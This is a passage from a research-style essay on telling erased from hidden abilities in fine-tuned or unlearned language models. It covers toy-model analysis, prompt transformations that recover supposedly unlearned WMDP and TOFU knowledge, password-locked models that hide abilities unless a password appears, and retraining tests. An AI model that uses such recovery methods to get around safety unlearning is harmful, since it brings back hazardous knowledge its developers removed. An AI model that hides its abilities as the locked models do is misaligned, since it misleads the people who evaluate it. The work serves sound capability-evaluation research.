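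In the error formula, the term that matters for learning contains r and w only as a product, so a training step changes each in proportion to the other. In the erased model, w = 1 and training has to recover r, so the first step already makes real progress. In the hidden model, r = 1 and training has to recover w. In a never-trained control, both start at 0.01, and each grows slowly because the other is small. If both started at exactly zero, training would never change either.

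The formula also shows roughly how long the process takes. Suppose training minimises E, which is also the average error over all tasks, by gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01. The next table gives the number of steps until the error reaches 0.35, calculated from the formula rather than reported by Lee and colleagues. Training can change each of the 25 entries of the regression block separately in the first column, but only their common scale, r, in the second.

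| Starting model | Steps, all 25 entries trained | Steps, only the scale trained |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden (r = 1, w = 0) | 34 | 30 |
| Erased (r = 0, w = 1) | 110 | 30 |
| Never trained, r and w both 0.01 | 510 | 230 |
| Never trained, r and w both 0.5 | 52 | 27 |

The erased model relearns four to eight times as fast as the control that starts near zero. It has no regression block, and its speed comes only from the part of V that uses answers, which is already in place. By the previous section's working definition, the ability is not fully erased. Fast relearning shows that something useful remains, but it may not be the part that learns from demonstrations.

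The conclusion also depends on the choice of control. In both columns, an untrained control that starts with both numbers at 0.5 learns faster than the erased model relearns. In the second column, the hidden and erased models take equally long to relearn, so relearning time can't distinguish them.

Other work suggests that these effects extend beyond the arithmetic of this model. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) finds that the scale of the starting attention weights can change how quickly a learned quantity grows, because larger factors amplify the effect of each training step. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) shows that when a one-layer model that retrieves items from its prompt is trained from zero, the value matrix changes while attention is still spread almost evenly over the prompt. A model that already has a suitable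 value matrix could skip that stage. Step counts are harder to generalize because, according to *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026), earlier research on linear attention found markedly different learning paths depending on whether the query and key weights formed one matrix, as they do here, or two.

### Repairing one number

Restoring an ability by editing a model's weights does not show that the ability was there all along. Setting a single weight, w, to 1 in the hidden model lowers its error on the new task to 0.112. But adding the identity matrix to the regression block of the erased model, which sets r to 1, also lowers its error to exactly 0.112.

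The second repair is slightly less complete. It leaves the constant q at 9, which with only twenty demonstrations adds so much noise that the error is about 4.5. The zero-shot error on θ₀ also rises from 0.1 to 0.88. Lee and colleagues prove the related result that a small training step on prompts with demonstrations worsens this model's zero-shot answers. Setting q to 0 removes the noise, and the repaired erased model then has the same weights as the repaired hidden model.

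The size of a repair doesn't show whether it uncovered an ability or supplied one. The identity matrix is small and easy to describe, but in this task a researcher who adds it is supplying the entire comparison between inputs that fine-tuning removed. Setting r to 1 in a never-trained control with w = 0.01 leaves its error at 1.08, so the same repair works on the erased model only because that model still uses answers. Setting w to 1 in the control instead also leaves its error at 1.08. Unlike the control, each of the two fine-tuned models retains half of what the regression needs.

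The two models tie only because the example's five inputs are independent and have the same variance. In general, the regression block has to be the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix, which describes how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together. If the first input had variance 4 and the others 1, the block would need 1/4 in the first place on its diagonal and 1 in the others, so no multiple of the identity would work. With five correlated inputs, the block contains 15 separate numbers. The hidden model would still have them, and changing w alone would still restore the ability. To repair the erased model, someone would have to measure those 15 numbers and put them in. A repair is stronger evidence that an ability was hidden if it supplies a smaller share of the task information the ability requires.

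### What carries over to larger models

Linear attention omits two parts of a full transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It has no softmax, which turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to one, and no feedforward layers between attention layers. *Context Collapse* (2026) defends this simplification because linear attention trains in similar ways to full transformers and does at least as well on linear regression. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) finds that several softmax attention heads trained on the same kind of task perform much like a corrected form of gradient descent. This supports using the small model to study how demonstrations work, at least for regression, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning a language model removes a corresponding block.

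Lee and colleagues solved for the best weights and also trained their small models, and the measured errors matched the formulas. Versions with separate query and key matrices, or with two attention heads, showed similar trends. The researchers describe their experiment on exam questions as illustrative rather than conclusive.

Some of the example's lessons apply beyond linear attention. A prompt can contain an answer that its writer worked out, a probe can be strong enough to do the task itself, a starting model can have an advantage in one component but not in another, and a repair can supply the missing information. These are reasons to use controls whatever the size of the model.

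The proof that the erased model can't be rescued by rewriting the demonstrations and the question separately is specific to the toy model, where r is the only route by which a demonstration can affect how the model treats the question. A language model has many layers, and if fine-tuning destroyed the comparison in one of them, the model might still make it in another when given a different prompt. It would therefore be harder to show that every prompt of this kind fails, and such a failure would be weaker evidence that the ability was erased. The step counts and the tie between the two repairs are also specific to the toy model.

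A language model may also lack the small model's clean division between a part that compares inputs and a part that uses answers. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* trained transformers on sequences governed by several independent processes, so the researchers knew which separate calculations the models had to perform. The task constrained only the attention heads' combined contribution, so the heads didn't have to divide the work in the same way. If few-shot ability in a language model is spread out like this, fine-tuning could damage it without setting any identifiable block to zero, and researchers could not tell whether it was erased or hidden by inspecting one matrix.

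## Does failure under every prompt show that the ability is erased?

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to look for a hidden ability, because it doesn't change the weights and anyone with access to the model can try it. Suppose a fine-tuned model can't sort reviews under the invented labels "foo" and "bar" when the demonstrations are in English, but sorts them well when the same reviews appear in Spanish. Translating the reviews doesn't teach the model to sort them, so it must still have most of what the task requires. A failure in Spanish would be much harder to interpret, because the ability might be gone, fine-tuning might have suppressed it in both languages, or the model might read Spanish badly.

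Success under changed prompts is stronger evidence than failure, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a hidden ability and an erased one seem equally likely before testing. A set of changed prompts brings out a hidden ability 60% of the time (this rate is its detection power) and produces a misleading success in 5% of models that have lost the ability. Success then raises the probability that the ability is hidden from 50% to 92%, while failure lowers it only to 30%. For failure to be as convincing as success is here, the prompts would have to bring out about 92% of hidden abilities.

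### What a change of prompt could reveal

A prompt transformation is a rule for rewriting a prompt without changing the task. Different transformations test different guesses about how fine-tuning might have hidden a few-shot ability.

| Transformation | What success would suggest | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Translating the demonstrations and the question | Suppression is tied to the language of the fine-tuning data | The model already knew the task in the other language |
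| Rephrasing the instruction or the text around it | Suppression depends on familiar wording | The new instruction explains the task |
| Changing the answer format | The model used the demonstrations but answered in a form the scoring rejected | The new format has fewer options, so guessing works better |
| Replacing the label words | A habit attached to the old labels overrode the demonstrations | The new labels hint at what they mean |
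| Adding demonstrations | The ability survives but needs more examples | One of the added examples nearly repeats the test question |
| Learning a soft prompt | Some input brings the ability out, even if no wording does | Training the prompt taught the task |

A soft prompt consists of vectors instead of words, and these are trained while the model's weights stay fixed. Prefix-tuning puts learned vectors into every attention layer. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which introduced the method, ranks word prompts, learned input vectors and full prefixes in increasing order of expressive power. A more expressive prompt can reach more hidden abilities, but it can also more easily supply an ability the model lacks.

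### Prompt tests on unlearned facts

The larger prompt experiments concern facts that researchers had trained models to forget. They show how well prompts detect hidden knowledge, but they don't measure few-shot ability.

In 2024, Doshi and Stickland applied RMU and another unlearning method, LLMU, which pushes a model's predictions away from the text to be forgotten, to Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They then turned the test questions into poems, translated them, replaced their technical terms with common words, or put five solved questions from another subject before them. They reported that these changes raised accuracy by up to 1750%.

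That figure comes from Llama after LLMU, on WMDP's questions about cyberattacks. Its accuracy was 1.0% in English and 17.8% in Farsi, while the original model scored 46.6% and random guessing would give 25%. Of the questions it answered, it got 51.4% right in English and 46.8% in Farsi. Dividing overall accuracy by these figures shows that it answered about 2% of the questions in English and 38% in Farsi. As with the RMU model, translation mostly made the model answer more often. The result is still evidence of hidden knowledge, because a model that had lost the material shouldn't match the original's accuracy on more than a third of the questions, unless those questions were easy.

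A less dramatic gain in the same work is more convincing. After LLMU, Llama's accuracy on a general biology test rose from 11.7% to 39.6% when the prompt began with five solved chemistry questions. That is well above guessing but far below the original 69.6%. However, Doshi and Stickland report the best result from many prompts, which favours prompts that scored well by chance. In one of their twelve comparisons, no changed prompt beat the original wording.

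In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish models that don't know an answer from models that know it but don't give it. They tested eight unlearning techniques on models from three families (Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3), using WMDP's biology questions and reworded versions of them. They scored the model's written answer and also recorded which of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability, even if it wrote something else. When the Zephyr model unlearned with RMU failed to give a valid letter, its most probable letter was correct 25.2% of the time, about what guessing would give, so there was no hidden preference for the right letter. None of 19 reworded versions of the questions raised the accuracy of its most probable letter above 33.4%.

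ELM, short for Erasure of Language Memory, was the technique that prompting could partly reverse. A Zephyr model treated with ELM scored about 30%, but 57.3% when a passage of meaningless Hindi text preceded each question. The original model scored 66.5%. If we subtract the 25% expected from guessing, the Hindi text raised the treated model's score from about an eighth of the original's to more than three quarters. The same text raised ELM versions of Mistral-7B from 28.9% to 47.2% and of Llama-3-8B from 34.5% to 59.2%. The passage contains no biology and is the same for every question, so it can't have supplied the answers, which makes these results very strong evidence that the knowledge was hidden.

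The other seven techniques held up. Three of them (RMU, Representation Rerouting, and PullBack & proJect) left general ability roughly intact. The other four (Tamper Attack Resistance, Gradient Difference, Representation Noising, and RMU combined with adversarial training) also lowered scores on general questions, so some of their resistance may come from broader damage. This comparison is rough because the general test had only 100 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about five points.

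A model can fail under 19 kinds of rewording and still retain nearly all the knowledge. Jang and colleagues found that a Zephyr model failed in this way after RMU, which they describe as robust knowledge removal. But Doshi and Stickland had almost fully restored the same model's biology score by further training, so Jang and colleagues' result can't support that description.

Prompts can sometimes recover forgotten answers after RMU, too. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) identified the words in each question that had mattered most to the original model's answer, then added a sentence telling the unlearned model to focus on some of them. Across six unlearning methods, this recovered on average 51.2% of the forgotten answers about news articles, 30.7% about the Harry Potter books and 54.4% on WMDP. For RMU, the figures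 were 9.5%, 14.3% and 63.4%.

The high WMDP figure may partly reflect guessing, because Zhang and colleagues tried different subsets of the important words. If one success among several attempts counts as recovery, a model that guessed at random each time on four-option questions would recover 58% of its answers within three attempts. Guessing is a smaller concern for the news and book questions, which don't offer four options, and RMU held up best on those questions.

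### The 2026 comparison on invented authors

Invented facts avoid one of these difficulties, because a model can't have learned them anywhere else. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the full set, then used four unlearning methods to remove two of the authors (40 questions). On ordinary questions, three of the methods produced models that scored at least 0.919 out of 1 for statistical similarity to a model never trained on those two authors.

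Under eight kinds of adversarial prompt, however, the average success rate was 72.8% to 84.3% for the unlearned models, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning. With plain translation into seven languages, only 33 of 1,116 responses (2.95%) counted as leaks. An evaluator who tried only translation might have concluded that the facts were gone.

The two rates aren't comparable, as Gupta and colleagues point out. For the adversarial prompts, another language model judged how much of the answer had leaked, while for the translations they measured how many words a response shared with the reference answer. No response to the Arabic, Hindi or Japanese questions counted as a leak. The models may not have known the answers, but a word-overlap score would also show no leaks if they answered in those languages and the reference was in English. The 1,116 responses come from asking each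 of the four unlearned models 279 translated questions, so there is no score for the model before unlearning to show how many leaks this test can detect.

The high rates under adversarial prompts are uncertain too. In one of the successes shown, the model gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which it could have guessed from his name. A manual check of ten responses agreed with the automatic verdict in only seven. In one disagreement, the model invented an architect father and a journalist mother for an author whose parents were a florist and a game developer, and the judge counted this as a leak. But other responses reproduced details that would be very hard to guess, such as the author's Prix Goncourt, so at least some of the facts had survived.

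A control model that had never seen the two authors would show how much of the success rate comes from guessing and from the judge's errors. If the control scored 40% under the same adversarial prompts, one method's 74.7% would amount to 73% of the possible recovery. If the control scored 70%, it would amount to only 27%.

### How many prompts are enough?

Nobody can test every prompt, because there is no complete list of them, but a tester can define a family of transformations and sample from it at random. If a fraction p of the family would restore the ability, the chance that 300 independent samples all fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when p is 0.99%, so after 300 failures the 95% upper bound on p is about 1%. For n samples that all fail, the bound is about 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 samples.

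The bound assumes that the samples are independent. If a tester makes 300 prompts by slightly varying ten templates, and all versions of a template succeed or fail together, the tester effectively has only ten samples, and the upper bound rises to 26%. The bound also assumes that the tester would notice each success. If a small set of test questions detects only 80% of the transformations that work, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.2%.

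Even with a valid upper bound of 1% on the share of prompts that work, a family of a million prompts could still contain 10,000 working ones, and someone who searches deliberately may find one much sooner than random sampling. When Jang and colleagues tested one ELM model with ten rewordings, the Hindi filler worked far better than the rest. A tester who had chosen five of the ten at random would have missed it half the time.

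The bound also doesn't apply to transformations outside the tested family. Translating the questions into Hindi left the ELM model at about 28%, but putting Hindi filler before the English questions raised it to 57.3%. Three hundred failed translations wouldn't have ruled out the filler working. Someone who thinks the ability is only suppressed can always point to an untested family, and whether they can keep giving that reply indefinitely is a separate problem.

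### When the prompt supplies the ability

Success under some prompt is strong evidence that the ability survived only if the prompt doesn't supply the solution. In the small regression model, a demonstration can contain the answer to the question. Theorists have also asked how much a prompt can add to what a full transformer can do.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, found a limit. Suppose that, when an attention layer processes the question, it gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three demonstrations. A learned vector placed in front of them can take half of the attention, which leaves 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The first demonstration still gets twice the weight of the second. If the vector takes a share α of the attention, the layer's output changes from t to

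t′ = (1 − α) t + α v

where v is what the added vector contributes. The prefix can weaken the original output and push it in the direction v, but it can't make this layer prefer the second demonstration to the first. Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts and prefixes can bring out or combine skills from pretraining but can't teach a task that needs new attention patterns. If this held generally, success under a changed prompt would nearly always mean that the ability was hidden.

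It doesn't hold that generally, because the vector changes what the next layer receives, so relative attention can change there. With several vectors, the push can also differ between questions. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) makes this second point and reports that longer prefixes alter a model's attention more. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), which Petrov wrote with other colleagues, proves that with suitable weights, a prefix can make a single attention head approximate any continuous function, and gives bounds on the prefix length needed. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that there is a single fixed transformer that can compute any computable function when given the right prompt.

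Those theorems allow the weights to be specially chosen, so they might seem irrelevant to a model that training happened to produce. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, closed most of that escape. They took a one-layer transformer with random, untrained weights and showed that a soft prompt can almost always make it approximate any function from a broad class of continuous ones. The method is an old statistical one, in which the prediction for a new input x is an average of known answers yᵢ, weighted by how close their inputs xᵢ are to x:

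f(x) ≈ Σ Kᵢ yᵢ / Σ Kᵢ, where Kᵢ = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2h²)

The number h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Softmax attention also computes an average with exponential weights, so each example needs only one prompt vector that produces the right weight and the right answer. If we expand the squared distance, the part that depends only on x is the same for every example and cancels out. The rest is linear in x, so Hsu and Lai can find each vector by solving linear equations that involve the random weights.

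This matters especially for few-shot ability because Hsu and Lai's recipe encodes each example separately, without using the question, so someone who knows the weights can apply it to the examples of any new task. An untrained network then predicts from those examples, although it never acquired the ability to learn from demonstrations. In the small regression model, rewriting each demonstration separately couldn't restore the ability in the erased version, because its comparison of inputs was exactly zero. Random weights are almost never exactly zero, and a well-designed encoding can use them.

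*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that soft prompts still have limits. Under certain assumptions about a one-layer transformer's weights, there are small datasets that no soft prompt can make it memorise. The paper's example uses two inputs that share a token, whereas each of Hsu and Lai's inputs is a single vector, so the prompt has no relations within the input to rearrange. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) lists approximating discrete functions by prompting as an open problem, and classifying texts means approximating such a function.

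Learned prompts often achieve much less in practice than the theorems permit. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) trained a model to predict tosses of coins whose bias could be anywhere from 0 to 1, then tried to adapt it to a task with only two kinds of coin. Soft prompts improved its predictions but couldn't make them optimal. A sequence of tosses can concentrate such a model's estimate of the bias around one value, but the new task requires an estimate split between two. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a learned prefix on a randomly initialised GPT-2 did barely better than always giving the most common label, which suggests that the prefix had learned that label and little else. These results make it less likely that an ordinary prompt supplies an ability by accident, but a tester who trains a prompt should still measure what it adds.

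### Rules for a fair prompt

A fair prompt may remove whatever keeps the model from using an ability, but it must not supply what the model should produce by using it. Five rules help keep prompts fair when the ability is learning from demonstrations.

1. Choose the transformation on other tasks and fix it before scoring. Otherwise the search can find a prompt that happens to suit the test questions.
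2. Rewrite each demonstration and the question separately, and add no facts about the task. An instruction such as "foo means praise" would tell the model what it should have learned from the demonstrations.
3. Limit how much information the prompt writer can add. Choosing one of 1,000 ready-made templates conveys at most 10 bits, too few to encode the answers to 100 questions with two options each. Petrov and colleagues show that a single learned vector can, in a suitable transformer, specify an answer for every possible one-word question.
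4. Check that the demonstrations matter. If the model does as well without them, it isn't learning from them. The label swap described earlier is a second check.
5. Run the same search on a never-trained control. It isn't enough to give the control the prompt that worked on the tested model, because a learned prompt may fit only one set of weights. Hsu and Lai's random network would look incapable with a prompt built for another network and capable with its own.

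These rules make success more informative, but they also make testers miss more hidden abilities. For example, an ability might appear only with a long learned prompt that breaks the third rule. Testers can still try such a prompt, but they should rely on the comparison with the control and not treat success as proof.

### What a complete failure can establish

Suppose a model scored 90% on new two-label sorting tasks before fine-tuning. Testers then draw 300 prompt transformations at random from a stated list of translations, fillers, formats and label words, and none raises the fine-tuned model's score above 60%. They can say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1% of the transformations on the list would raise it above 60%. This is stronger evidence of erasure if the same prompts succeed on a known-hidden control, a model deliberately trained not to show an ability it has, because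 the testers then know that their prompts can uncover at least one kind of suppression.

When every prompt fails, we can conclude at most that prompts of the tested kinds almost never bring out the ability at the stated level, and that they probably would have if fine-tuning had hidden it the way the control does. This may be most of what a developer needs to know about a model that people can reach only through prompts. But it doesn't show that the ability was erased, as the RMU model's recovery after further training showed.

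## Does slow relearning show that the ability is erased?

Further training can recover knowledge that prompting doesn't, so the amount of training a model needs to regain an ability is evidence about what it had kept. If a fine-tuned model regains its few-shot ability in 50 steps, and a similar model that never had the ability needs 5,000, the fine-tuned model must have kept something useful. Slow relearning is harder to interpret. The ability may be gone, but the model may also have become slow to learn anything, or the researchers may have chosen a poor learning rate.

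In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus used relearning to study memory. He memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and measured how long he took to learn them again. After a day he needed about a third less time than at first, and after a month about a fifth less. He called this reduction "savings". It showed that he retained traces of lists he could no longer recite.

Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut described a related effect in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (1987). They taught a neural network a set of associations, disturbed them by training it on new ones, and then retrained it on only a few of the old ones. The rest of the old associations also improved. The same weights stored all the associations, so undoing the damage to some undid much of the damage to the others.

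For a language model, we can define savings as

savings = 1 − (recovery cost of the tested model / learning cost of the control)

Recovery is measured by the data, training steps or computation needed to bring the ability back to a stated level. Savings are the fraction by which the tested model needs less than the control. Savings of 0 mean the tested model has no advantage, savings near 1 mean it had almost nothing left to learn, and negative savings mean it learns more slowly.

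### The control decides the verdict

Ebbinghaus could compare relearning with his own first learning, but researchers cannot do this for a language model's few-shot ability, because the model acquired it during pretraining along with everything else. They need another model for comparison, and the result depends heavily on which one they pick.

Suppose a fine-tuned model needs 4,800 training steps to get back to 80% accuracy on sorting tasks with invented labels. A control model that reads English equally well but never learned to use demonstrations needs 5,000 steps to reach the same accuracy. The fine-tuned model needs 4% fewer steps, a savings that could easily be chance variation between training runs. A network with random weights needs 100,000 steps because it must also learn to read, so savings measured against it are 95%. The ability therefore appears erased when the fine-tuned model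 is compared with the control, but almost entirely intact when it is compared with the random network.

People sometimes propose counting an ability as erased only if relearning it takes as much training as learning it from scratch, which is much too strict if "from scratch" means starting from random weights. In the example, 95,000 of the 100,000 steps teach things the fine-tuned model never lost, such as English vocabulary and the habit of answering a question after it appears. A model could meet this criterion only if it had also lost nearly everything else it had learned.

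Requiring zero savings against a never-trained control is more sensible, but it can still be demanding. Without its regression block, the small regression model had lost the part that learns from demonstrations, but it still had savings of 78% to 87% against a control that started near zero.

Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that relearning time means little unless we know how long a model that never had the knowledge would take to learn it. Obtaining such a model usually means repeating the pretraining, which takes a lot of compute, so most experiments on large models either omit this control or look for a workaround.

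### Abilities that came back quickly

The control is practical to run on small models. Jain and colleagues trained small transformers on strings from an artificial grammar, where one task was to count how often a, b or c appeared. They fine-tuned the models for 10,000 iterations to count only b and then trained them to count a again, which they call reverse fine-tuning. The models did well at counting a again within 100 to 1,000 iterations if b had been reasonably common in the original counting questions, but needed about 3,000 if only one question in a thousand had been about b.

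As a control, Jain and colleagues took a model pretrained to count b and trained it to count a. It reached perfect accuracy after 4,500 iterations, and only with the larger of two learning rates. Savings were therefore roughly 78% to 98% in the easier case and 33% in the harder one. These figures probably understate how much the models had kept, because the control could already count one letter and only had to switch to another. A control that had never been trained to count would presumably have taken longer.

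The same researchers ran a more realistic test on models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned the models in six ways to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. They gave the same twist training to a control model that had never seen a story with a twist. Before this training, four of the six fine-tuned models still included twists in 31% to 69% of their stories, so they had not completely stopped writing them. The other two included twists in 12% of their stories, the same as the control.

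| Stories with a twist (%) | Before retraining | 30 iterations | 300 iterations | 3,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fine-tuned model | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Second fine-tuned model | 12 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
| Control that never saw twists | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

The second model had reached 44% by the 30-iteration check and the control by the 300-iteration check, so savings at that level were around 90%. The first model was also well ahead of the control early on, but it never reached the 81% that the control achieved by the end, so it shows no savings if the target is 81%. A claim about savings therefore has to specify the level of recovery, and it is safer to report the whole learning curve.

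These percentages are also noisy. Nearly all of them are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only 16 stories. If so, 56% is nine stories and 31% is five. The models' prediction errors are better evidence. Jain and colleagues report that within 30 to 300 iterations, the fine-tuned models' errors fell to a level the controls never reached.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models that researchers trained to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained the right password, so the missing abilities were known to be hidden. A few good training examples were often enough to restore the full ability without the password, and training on one locked ability could bring back others. This gives a rough idea of how little training recovery can take when an ability is intact. But ordinary fine-tuning may hide an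 ability in ways that a few examples can't undo.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Recovery through training doesn't prove that an ability was only hidden, because the training may have taught the model what it had lost. For facts, a researcher can get around this problem by retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others that can't be inferred from them. Hinton and Plaut's experiment used the same design.

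Deeb and Roger used this design on Llama 3 8B with four datasets: the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions, questions about dangerous knowledge, and invented birthdays. They divided each dataset into five parts of 157 questions, applied one of three unlearning methods to all five, retrained the model on four parts, and tested it on the fifth. If the model could again answer the questions in the fifth part, it couldn't have learned the answers from the retraining data.

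The recovery rate is the retrained model's accuracy divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. It exceeded 88% in every test where unlearning had left the model's other abilities mostly intact. This slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because a model can get about 25% of four-option questions right by guessing. If the original scored 65%, a model that only guessed would have a recovery rate of 38%, and a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 57%, which is 80% of the original's margin over guessing. Even so, most of the facts had clearly survived.

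The invented birthdays are the best check on the method, because no model could have learned them elsewhere. A model that had never learned any of them scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Retraining on some birthdays therefore taught the model little or nothing about the rest.

Deeb and Roger also tested whether their method could find facts they knew the model still held. They taught a model invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. They then froze those layers and trained the second half to suppress the answers for some of the people. Accuracy on those people's birthdays fell to 32%, and retraining on some of these birthdays raised accuracy on the rest to 92%. But Deeb and Roger warn that the method might miss facts that a model suppresses separately, each in a different place.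 Retraining on some of the facts would then leave the others suppressed.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, retrained unlearned models on text that contained none of the answers. In one experiment, Llama-2-7b-chat memorised an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel and then underwent unlearning by gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the chosen text badly. The researchers gave it the first halves of 15 passages and scored how well it reproduced the second halves, from 0 to 1. The score was 0.84 before unlearning and 0.19 after it. Training on general facts about three of the characters, with no text from the excerpt, raised it to 0.78. After four other unlearning methods, the same training brought the score to between 0.44 and 0.72.

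This is strong evidence because nobody can work out the exact wording of a novel from facts about its characters. A similar experiment on dangerous biology and computer security gives weaker evidence. A language model rated Zephyr-7B's answers at 5.92 out of 10 before unlearning, 1.27 after it, and 6.2 after training on general paragraphs about related topics. The final score is higher than the original, so the paragraphs may have taught the model some background or a style of answer that the judge scored highly. Training a model that had never known the material on the same paragraphs would have shown how much they contributed, but Hu and colleagues didn't do this.

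They also trained a model on lists of first names in which "Anthony" and "Mark" appeared together, then used unlearning until it never produced the pair. Next, they trained it on lists that ended at "Anthony", so "Mark" never appeared in the new data. When the original lists had contained the pair seven times, the model produced it again in 8% of test prompts after 7 steps of the new training, 48% after 12 and 100% after 17. When the pair had appeared only once, it never came back.

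The relevance of the new text mattered just as much. Lists of women's names brought the pair back in 20% of cases, and gibberish did so in 9%. If Hu and colleagues had tried only gibberish, they might have concluded that unlearning had removed most of the association. So if a model doesn't recover after training on one kind of data, that is weak evidence of erasure, especially if the data has little to do with what the model lost.

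The cleanest controlled comparison comes from image recognition. In one experiment in *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tried to make a network forget a tenth of the aeroplane pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They chose these pictures because they looked unusual. After unlearning, the network classified about 50% of them correctly. The researchers then trained it further on only the pictures it was supposed to remember, and its accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%. A network trained from the start without the forgotten pictures stayed at 50% under the same further training.

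That control rules out the explanation that the remaining pictures teach a network to recognise the unusual aeroplanes. Siddiqui and colleagues also found that unlearned networks behaved much like the retrained one on typical aeroplanes, because a network can recognise a typical aeroplane without having seen that particular picture. This is another reason to test few-shot ability on tasks that models can't do without demonstrations.

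### Did the training teach the ability or bring it out?

Retraining is much harder to separate from testing for an ability than for a list of separate facts. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't necessarily elicit an existing ability, because good enough training examples can teach a model behaviour it wouldn't have produced by itself. One response is to measure how much the model learned from the new data, since it should need little information to recover a hidden ability but a lot to learn an absent one.

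Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this idea into a number of bits. Before the model trains on each example, record how surprised it is by the correct label, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave that label. Add up these values over all n training examples, each counted when the model first meets it. Then subtract n times the average surprise of the finished model on new test examples. The result is the excess description length (EDL):

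EDL = Σ (surprise before training on example i) − n × (final surprise on test examples)

The subtraction removes the surprise that would remain however long the model trained, so the result measures how much the model learned that helps it with new cases. If the labels are random, the model can't learn anything that helps with new cases, so the EDL is zero on average.

An invented example shows the difference between bringing out an ability and teaching it. Two models train on 1,000 examples with two possible labels. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per label, and both finish at 0.1 bits. The first model's loss drops to 0.1 bits after ten examples. Its total loss is 10 × 1 + 990 × 0.1 = 109 bits, and subtracting 1,000 × 0.1 leaves an EDL of 9 bits. The second model's loss falls steadily over all 1,000 examples, so it averages 0.55 bits per label and the EDL is 550 − 100 = 450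 bits. The two models have the same accuracy before and after training, but the second learned fifty times as much from the data.

Donoway and colleagues expect the two cases to differ in the total learned and in how much each further example adds. When training brings out an existing ability, each example adds less than the one before. When it teaches a new ability, the contribution per example can rise at first, because the model may need to see many parts of a task before any of them helps with new cases. They also warn that early examples may only teach the answer format, so they recommend measuring surprise only on the answer, not on the surrounding text. This matters for few-shot ability because a fine-tuned model that keeps replying "True" or "False" may need only a handful of examples to start giving the right kind of answer, but several thousand to use the demonstrations properly.

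In a useful test of the whole approach, researchers first taught a model a skill such as multiplication, so they knew the skill was present. A later arithmetic task then looked like elicitation rather than teaching, and the information needed fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* reports a similar gap across several model families and kinds of task, and finds that a few bits from a single example are sometimes enough to bring out much of a model's best performance.

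Another way to limit how much the training can teach is to let it change very few weights. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training a few thousand to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. A hundred 16-bit parameters can store at most 1,600 bits, which seems too little to hold a new general skill, so most of the improvement probably came from what the model already had.

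The amount of training data can serve the same purpose, though less reliably. According to *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, training on 29 worked solutions written by another model greatly improved the reasoning of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct, but the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse. This suggests that the 29 solutions didn't contain the whole skill, because otherwise the smaller models should have benefited too. But the smaller models aren't proper controls, because larger models often learn more from the same data. The 32-billion-parameter version might have learned something new that the others couldn't.

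All these measures depend on how the training is done. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL changes with the training algorithm, so a badly chosen learning rate can make a hidden ability look as if it had to be taught. Judging whether 450 bits is a lot also requires a control, or at least a reference case. If a never-trained control also needs 450 bits, the tested model had no advantage on this measure, but if the control needs 50,000, the tested model had kept a great deal of the ability.

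### Models that learn everything slowly

A model may relearn slowly because fine-tuning damaged its ability to learn. Neural networks that train for a long time on a series of tasks can become slower to learn anything new. Such a model would have low savings whether or not its few-shot ability had survived.

The natural check is to teach both models an unrelated skill that neither has, such as reading an invented alphabet. The step counts below are made up.

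| Model | Steps to regain or learn few-shot ability | Steps to learn the unrelated skill |
|---|---|---|
| Never-trained control | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Fine-tuned model A | 4,800 | 1,000 |
| Fine-tuned model B | 4,800 | 2,000 |
| Fine-tuned model C | 12,000 | 1,000 |

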